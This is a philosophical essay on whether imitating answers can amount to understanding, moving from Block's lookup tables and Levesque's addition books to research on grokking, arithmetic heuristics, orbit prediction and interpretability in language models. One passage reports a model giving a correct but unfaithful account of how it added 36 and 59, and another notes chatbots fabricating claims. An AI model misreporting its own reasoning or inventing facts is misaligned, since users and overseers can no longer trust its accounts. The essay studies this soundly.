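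That reply also applies to the constitutive claim, which is about what understanding is. A defender might answer that the claim concerns unlimited imitation and that every table eventually runs out of answers. Block pointed out that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. A person needs no new abilities to go on for another hour, whereas the table would have to be vastly larger, but this is a difference in how they work, not in what they have said. Block also imagined programmers who never see the judge's questions but keep adding to the store forever. If that is conceivable, the constitutive claim does not hold for every conceivable imitator.

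McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes even this. He supposes that scientists have a program that models a human mind, and that a second program automatically converts it into a table, so nobody has to think of the puns. He argues that the table would be an optimised version of the first program, so anyone who credited that program with a mind should credit the table with one too. This is a good answer to the remark that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. But Block had said that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because the machine does so little with what it stores. Similarly, if somebody used Book B to compile Book A, a person reading Book A would still only be looking up totals.

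We can still make the narrower claim that nothing that could exist in our universe could imitate understanding for long just by looking up whole answers. Copeland and Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world, and the same is true of an examiner. The contrast with pain also holds in a weaker form, since a woman who wants to get out of a meeting can fake pain, while faking understanding by looking up answers would take a store larger than the universe.

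Another reply to Block is to add a condition, such as that storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block regarded this as surrender, because it admits that what happens inside the machine matters. It is surrender for anyone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour. Adding the condition does less damage to the argument for the asymmetry thesis, because step 2 was already about what produces the answers. But step 3 must then require the answerer itself to do the tracking, not merely to give answers that somebody else worked out.

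### Adding with pictures of birds

Levesque grants that someone who has learnt Book B may not know that he is adding. If the book replaced the ten digits with pictures of ten birds, he would learn that an owl and a heron make a wren followed by a duck, and might think it was a game. Levesque says that this person would still know how to add. Likewise, Bob, who speaks French, knows how to speak Alice's first language even if he doesn't know that it is French.

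This seems right about know-how. If someone told the man which bird stood for which digit, he could add up a restaurant bill straight away. But he doesn't yet understand numbers. He can't explain why he carries a bird to the next column, because the book doesn't include the fact that ten ones make one ten. He also can't say whether three odd numbers could add up to an even number, unless he works out for himself what the birds represent.

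Searle could therefore accept everything Levesque says about Book B and treat it as a smaller version of his own room. Levesque's paper is open to this reply because it doesn't distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding it and being intelligent. It is natural to say that the man knows how to add without realising it, but much less natural to say that Searle knows Chinese without realising it, since he couldn't use it to ask for lunch.

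But the questions in the Summation Room are only about totals. An examiner testing whether someone understood addition would also ask about carrying and odd numbers, and Book B has no answers to those questions. A book that did would need to include information about quantities, and if someone mastered it, it would be harder to name anything they still didn't understand. So Book B shows that correct sums are a poor test of whether someone understands numbers, as textbook problems were for the students in Seoul, but it doesn't show that someone could pass an unlimited examination on numbers without understanding them.

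### From sums to conversation

Levesque doesn't need the analogy with addition to rule out a table of stored answers for Chinese, because Shieber's estimate is about conversation itself. He needs it for the claim that once a table is ruled out, only the real ability is left. This is plausible for addition because we know the right total for every list and are willing to call any general way of reaching it addition. Nobody has a comparable account of what counts as understanding Chinese, and Levesque himself says that at present we can describe the book in Searle's room only vaguely.

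A remark also usually has thousands of acceptable replies, while a list of numbers has only one correct total. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block reports that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. A program can keep a conversation going with vague replies like this, but it can't use them to produce a correct twelve-digit total. A task with more possible inputs is harder to handle with a table, but it isn't always harder to fake in other ways.

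Levesque would rightly object that ELIZA fails as soon as someone sets out to test it, and that he was talking about unrestricted conversation. His analogy works better for a physics examination than for conversation, because many physics questions have one right answer. The examiner can ask for the height of the tides at any distance and under any law of gravity. A table would need an entry for each combination of distance and law. Someone who knows that tides weaken by one more power of the distance than gravity does can answer all these questions from that rule, which describes how tides depend on gravity.

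### Rules that are usually right

Levesque considers only two ways to produce the answers: looking them up or using a method that works for every list. He leaves out a third, a collection of partial rules that each suit some cases and together usually give the right answer. Such a patchwork can be small enough to exist without being the real method.

Block had already suggested something like this, a hybrid machine with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott insists that anyone who argues from a look-up table must mean a complete table, not some vaguely imagined set of tricks. That is fair in a debate about tables, but it also means that an argument against tables doesn't apply to patchworks like Block's.

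Even at sums, a patchwork can do very well. Suppose someone adds two ten-digit numbers but, to decide whether to carry into a column, looks only at the three columns to its right. This method fails only when the digits in each of those three columns add up to exactly 9 and a carry from further right passes through them all. With random numbers, the answer would be right about 997 times in 1,000, and a test of a hundred random sums would reveal no mistakes nearly three times in four. But the method gives 90,000 for 55,554 + 44,446, when the answer is 100,000, so an examiner who suspected the shortcut could expose it by setting a single sum of this kind.

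Levesque could correctly reply that this person is not a counterexample, because he doesn't always produce the right total. Patchworks don't refute the constitutive claim either, because an unlimited examination would eventually reach the cases they get wrong. But real examinations end, and Shieber's standard would let an imitator pass even if a quarter of its conversations went wrong. The argument from size doesn't rule out a patchwork, because the three-column rule takes up no more room than Book B. A long run of right answers can therefore rule out a table without showing whether the answerer has the real method or a good patchwork.

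Examiners can learn more from the kind of mistake someone makes than from demanding perfection, because people who understand addition also make mistakes. Someone who forgot a carry because he was tired will probably find the error when he checks his work, but the man with the three-column rule will get 90,000 every time.

The line between a patchwork and the real method isn't always sharp. If the man looked at four columns instead of three, he would make less than a tenth as many mistakes, and if he looked at all of them he would be adding. He could also improve by memorising the sums he had got wrong, starting with 55,554 + 44,446. Looking at more columns brings him closer to Book B, and memorising sums brings him closer to Book A, although for a while his answers might be equally good either way.

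Levesque returned to such short cuts in *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014) and asked whether intelligence might be just a bag of tricks. He thought not, and argued that a science of intelligence should study what intelligent behaviour depends on, not settle for a good semblance of it. Researchers have to infer this from more questions when they study a person or a sealed room, but they can inspect a trained neural network for the rules it uses.

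## Neural networks trained to imitate

Engineers build a language model by training a large network to predict text. They cut books, websites and scientific papers into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the network gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. After enough rounds, the network can write new text by picking one likely token after another. At this stage, nobody labels what words refer to or which sentences are true. The network is trained only to continue text as people would, which makes it a test of the developmental claim that practising an imitation tends to produce understanding.

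Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced it. His example is a detective novel that ends with the culprit's name, which a reader can reliably predict only by solving the crime. Similarly, a network could memorise that a Moon twice as far away would raise tides an eighth as high, but physicists write about so many other cases that the simplest way to predict them all may be to model how tides depend on distance. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise reject the inference that a network with a simple training goal must merely be memorising. The opposite prediction is that such a network will learn which words go together but not what they mean, and that a good enough test will reveal this lack of understanding.

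### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the second prediction with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

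The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies that it's a cool idea, because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

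Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that no amount of text alone is enough to learn this relation. Searle had supposed that his room gave perfect answers and still denied that anything in it understood them. Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would eventually give wrong answers, so later systems could test their view.

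They tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In one reply, it suggested punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five in four attempts and gave no number in another. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

That prediction had already failed when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a larger model trained in the same way. Tom Brown and colleagues reported that when given a few worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in their test right, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. They searched its training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so it can't have been repeating most of the answers.

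Asking for advice about bears is a weaker test of understanding than asking for sums. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but their training text includes camping guides, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting. With the sums, the model had to answer problems that were not in its training text.

Bender and Koller considered the objection that, with enough text, the octopus might keep answering well without learning meaning. They thought it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Like Levesque, they overlooked the possibility of combining many rules that each cover only some cases. They also overlooked that text about sums might contain enough of the structure of addition for a network to find a method for adding.

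They were less clear about translation. They said that accurate translation by a system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. Someone can give that second answer after any success, which would make their prediction impossible to refute.

Part of the argument survives, because the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and neither could a model that had received only text. But text can convey a great deal about how things are related. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, found that they could read a rough map of the world from a language model's internal activity, even though the model had no direct experience of those places, just as Saunderson had no memory of seeing a rainbow.

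### Learning to add on a clock with 113 hours

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a much smaller network to see what it had learnt. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37 (150 − 113). The researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible sums and tested it on the rest. At each training step, the program ran the network on all the training sums and adjusted its weights once.

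After about 1,400 steps, the network had memorised the training sums but still did badly on the rest. By about step 14,000, it was getting nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

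Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's final method from its weights. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn brings the total back to the beginning, as on a clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them by a rule that students learn at school:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

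It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the total. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible.

A single value of k isn't enough to pick out the right answer. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five values of k and added up the scores, so the right answer scored clearly highest. To check this account, the researchers deleted components of the network's calculation. Deleting the component for any of the five values made the network's answers worse, while deleting all the other components made them better.

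The improvement was less sudden than it looked from the test results. Between about steps 1,400 and 9,400, the general method was forming while the network still failed on new sums. Over the next 4,600 steps, the memorised answers faded and the test results improved sharply. The training program penalised large weights, and the general method needed less weight than thousands of memorised answers. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks typically become simpler inside during this change.

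This network began with something like an incomplete copy of Levesque's Book A, the table of totals, and ended with something like Book B, the short method for adding. An examiner who tested it only on the training sums would have noticed no difference between step 1,400 and step 14,000. Practice at giving answers clearly turned into a general method here, and the evidence includes the method itself as well as the answers.

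But unlike a language model, which is trained on whatever people wrote, the network was trained only on correct answers. It was also trained on only one kind of question. The 113 numbers were arbitrary symbols to it, as the bird pictures were to the man who learnt to add with them, and it could not have explained why 100 + 50 makes 37 on this clock.

### Partial rules in larger models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, describes a less tidy way that ordinary language models do arithmetic. It traces most of the models' correct answers to a fairly small set of artificial neurons, each of which follows a crude rule. For instance, one neuron might respond when the first number falls within a certain range and raise the scores of certain answers. No single rule gives the total, but the right answer usually gets the most support from all the rules together.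 The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed a different account of how three medium-sized models add, including two that Nikankin's group had studied. They found that the models represented numbers along a helix, and argued that the models added by combining angles, much like the network with the 113-hour clock. Both accounts could be partly right, since neurons that each appear to implement a crude rule may be carrying out parts of a more regular method.

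In the same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together, these partial rules make a complete method if the estimate always narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers, because only one of those numbers has the right last digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation is correct arithmetic, but it didn't describe what had happened in the network. The model had apparently learnt to explain addition from people's explanations and to do it in some other way. An examiner would normally take a correct total and a correct explanation as good evidence of understanding. Here the two came from separate abilities, and the examiner would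 have to ask more questions to find out how well they were connected.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict the positions of planets also learns Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler could make such predictions very accurately in the early seventeenth century, after working out that planets move in ellipses. Newton's law later explained the ellipses, and it also applies to many other things.

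A network with 109 million weights was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. From the positions of these bodies at regular intervals, it learned to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

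The researchers then trained the network further on the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system and had it predict the force at the rest, which it did badly. In a larger version with about 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program to search for formulas that fit the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Three of the formulas left out distance altogether, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

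The force on a planet depends on its mass, which the network couldn't have worked out from the positions because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. To make the test fairer, the researchers supplied two true forces from every system in it. Within a system, the force then varied only with distance. They also tried a simple statistical method that received the masses, positions and velocities directly. The formula-finding program recovered Newton's law from that method's answers every time.

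So the network could answer one kind of question about planets extremely well but not a closely related kind. Similarly, the students in Seoul had solved over a thousand textbook problems and still had trouble with basic concepts. The network isn't a counterexample to the constitutive claim, because an examiner could have exposed this gap by asking about forces.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The networks they trained on lists of moves chose legal moves over 99 per cent of the time. When they trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the same moves were legal on its board as on the real one. It had apparently learnt only as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

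The practice still helped with other questions, which supports the developmental claim in a modest form. In one test, networks had to say whether black or white had more discs on the board. A network that had first practised predicting moves got 96 per cent right, while the same kind of network without that practice got 75 per cent.

### Why the network stopped at Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins, each a separate token. The network started with no indication that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learnt how the bins were arranged. When Liu's group looked at its internal representation of a circular orbit, they found four blurred clouds of points. Without an accurate representation of distance, the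 network could hardly have learnt a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small errors to the positions during training, so that the networks learnt to cope with their own mistakes. These networks predicted orbits well, but they used Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing along it.

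The networks came to represent forces only when the researchers restricted them to the most recent positions. The reason is easiest to see with two. If r₀ is a planet's position now and r₋₁ its position a short time Δt ago, its next position is approximately

r₁ = 2r₀ − r₋₁ + aΔt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last adds the effect of a, the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where its speed is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If its horizontal position was 0.980 and is now 1, straight-line motion would take it to 1.020. Gravity pulls it back by 0.040, to 0.980. A network that has only these two positions can't reliably fit an ellipse, but it can predict the next position if it represents the pull of gravity.

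Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving every simulated sun the same mass, so their networks didn't have to work out how strongly each one pulled. Still, their results show that the failure wasn't inevitable. As with the 113-hour clock, the network found the more general method when its designers made a shortcut harder to take. A penalty on large weights discouraged the clock network from memorising, and a short memory kept Liu's networks from fitting ellipses. Whether practice leads to understanding seems to depend partly on which shortcuts the learner can take.

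Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and asked for the rest. The predictions were mostly poor. In the example they print, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is 27.0 units from its sun. Someone who suspected an inverse-square law could predict 0.0000323 at 25.6 units and check the law against the ten known values.

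These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they were a little like Feynman's students, who knew about polarised light but didn't think of the bay. But the task also required hundreds of calculations, and the test doesn't distinguish arithmetic mistakes from failure to recognise the law.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the same gap between stating something and using it. The name comes from the story that Grigory Potemkin put up fake villages to impress Catherine the Great. The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and,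 when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The study then measured how often they misapplied the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task after a correct definition | Average failure score |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is an example of the concept | 55% |
| Producing an example | 40% |
| Editing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

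The first score, 55 per cent, is twice the models' error rate. The researchers doubled the rate so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would count as complete failure. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is still a lot for systems that had just given the right definition.

People also state principles correctly and then misapply them, as students do with Newton's third law when asked about a truck hitting a car. But teachers know the usual misunderstandings and can write questions to catch them. A model may make mistakes that no student would, so it may pass an examination that works for students without understanding the subject. Judges with ordinary colour vision had the same problem when they questioned colour-blind people.

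All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the study on models from 2026, so its rates may not describe current systems. Good results on other tests don't show that the gap has closed unless those tests require models to both define and apply the same concept.

### Rewards for right answers

A model that has only learnt to predict text won't necessarily answer a question. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, points out that GPT-3's training text had not taught it to follow a question with an answer, so it might reword the question instead. This is a reasonable prediction, since many documents contain one question after another. Developers therefore began to train models further on examples of questions with good answers, and on people's ratings of the models' own replies.

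More recent models also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. As Kempt and Lavie (2026) describe in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, the model writes out a series of steps before it answers. If a program confirms that the result or the steps are right, the training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write similar steps in future. This is especially useful in mathematics and programming, where checking is often easy.

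Keller and Eisenmann report that models trained with these methods reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Two companies' systems each solved five of the six problems. The organisers set new problems every year, and solving one usually means finding an unfamiliar connection between ideas, so memorised solutions are of little use. The octopus that Bender and Koller imagined would have made little progress on them.

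This success doesn't show what imitation alone can achieve, because a model rewarded for correct proofs has practised being right as well as sounding like a mathematician. It is more like Collins, whom physicists corrected for years, than like someone who has only listened to physicists. The best evidence about imitation alone comes from earlier models such as GPT-3, which showed some general ability at arithmetic but were far from gold-medal standard.

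Under the constitutive claim, it doesn't matter how a system learnt to answer. But an olympiad, though demanding, is a written exam with no follow-up questions about the proofs.

### Judging understanding by what is inside

Beckmann and Queloz propose settling such questions by examining the mechanism that produces an answer. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it links many descriptions of one thing to a single internal representation. It understands the state of the world if it also represents facts that connect such things, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding if it has replaced many separate facts with a compact rule that connects them, as the network with the 113-hour clock did.

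Their main example of the first level is a pattern of activity that researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, by name or by description, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of the bridge. It was strongest for that bridge. To test whether the pattern influenced the model's answers or was only a by-product, the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which showed that the pattern affected its answers.

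Unlike an examination, this approach can distinguish a look-up table from a method even when both give the same answers. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that a single model can use a general principle for one question and a crude rule for the next. That fits the evidence better than an overall verdict on whether language models understand. A model's good answer to one question is then weaker evidence of how it will handle the next than a person's would be, because people who grasp a principle usually try to apply it, even if they sometimes forget.

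The approach works best for small networks, whose whole method researchers can write down. In a large model, they can usually trace only part of what leads to an answer. The approach also relies on their view of what understanding is, so Searle could accept all their findings and say that they had discovered more elaborate symbol manipulation. But he could no longer say that nobody knows whether anything inside a network tracks the structure of the subject, because in some cases researchers have found what does.

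Kempt and Lavie look instead at the steps a model writes out. They think that imitating the way people reason aloud can be a form of reasoning, because the model uses what it has written to break up a problem, detect mistakes and try another approach. On this view, imitating reasoning is like simulating addition, which is real addition, rather than like simulating a storm. A model's proof is a real proof if each line follows from the lines before it. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, argues similarly that a conversation with a chatbot is a real conversation, since each side's remarks change what the other says next.

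Neither paper concludes that models understand. Kempt and Lavie say that models can reason without fully understanding the concepts involved, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. Denis, drawing on Brandom, notes that people who assert something are responsible for defending it, and that a chatbot can produce a defence without having that responsibility. Unlike Brandom's parrot, a chatbot can usually say what follows from a remark. Whether it must also be answerable for what it says is a question about its standing among other speakers, and someone could understand physics perfectly well while refusing to answer for anything.

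Written steps are also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, its arithmetic was correct, but it described a different process from the one it had used. Steps are more likely to affect the answer when a model writes them first and then builds on them. Researchers can test this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Contact with the world

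Many sceptics think a model can't understand the things it writes about because it has had no contact with them. Kempt and Lavie discuss a version of this view from Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that people form expectations from theories about what causes what, while a model only has patterns in its data. If so, models should make mistakes when a familiar description hides an unfamiliar situation.

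Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment by Tomer Ullman (2023) that produced mistakes of this kind. In a standard puzzle, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could solve this. But when Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would expect chocolate, though a child who had held a plastic bag would know that the person could see the popcorn.

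Words could supply what the model was missing, though that result seems to be strong evidence that it needed experience of bags. Pi and colleagues (2025) later found that models got many such puzzles right when the researchers spelt out what the changes implied, for example that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. Words could also supply what was missing for the blind people who didn't know that elephants are grey.

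Bender and Koller also argue from how children learn. They cite a report that Dutch children who liked watching German television did not learn German from it. Children learn words from people who are attending to the same thing as they are, such as a cup on the table. This shows that children need more than a stream of speech, but it may not apply to a network that learns differently. A language model has to guess every token it trains on, and the training corrects each guess, whereas a child watching television doesn't have to guess anything. A model also trains on far more language than any child hears. Popescu-Belis compares the training text of the largest models to the contents of the greatest public libraries. He concludes that models may understand language "in their own ways", and that we can learn little from them about how people understand it.

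Current models often train on pictures and sound as well as text, so it is no longer true that they all learn only from words. Bender and Koller accepted that such training could teach some meaning. A stricter sceptic could say that understanding requires a body that acts and can be harmed. That is plausible for understanding pain, but it is harder to see what a body would add to an understanding of tides, which Saunderson could have taught his students without ever having seen the sea.

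### Collins on machines without an upbringing

Harry Collins had long argued that computers could not be intelligent because nobody can bring up a computer in a society. Language models are an awkward case for him because they have learnt language from what people say to one another, without doing any of the things people talk about, much as he says he learnt gravitational-wave physics.

Collins took up the problem in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge* (*AI & Society*, 2024). He was startled by how well the new systems handled language, and accepted that they could keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. But he argued that this is not the same as socialisation. Children learn early, from the people who raise them, that it matters whether something is true. A model first learns to produce sentences, and its developers try to teach it acceptable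 behaviour afterwards. He thought this explained why ChatGPT made things up as fluently as it stated facts.

His explanation is plausible, but the remedy may be less social than he suggests. Training on checked answers steers a model toward true answers, at least in subjects where a program can do the checking. It helps less with questions such as whether to believe Joseph Weber's 1996 paper, which specialists ignored because of what they knew about him. A model can learn that kind of thing only if someone has written it down.

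A model can also fall behind, as Collins did on gravity gradients, if it can't search for work newer than its training text. Even with search, it has to identify which new papers specialists take seriously.

Collins suggested that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to go through something like a child's early socialisation. This is a considerable change from his earlier view, since it implies that models lack an upbringing because of how engineers currently build them, not because computers could never have one. In the meantime, he was more worried about who was doing the socialising and about people adapting to the machines.
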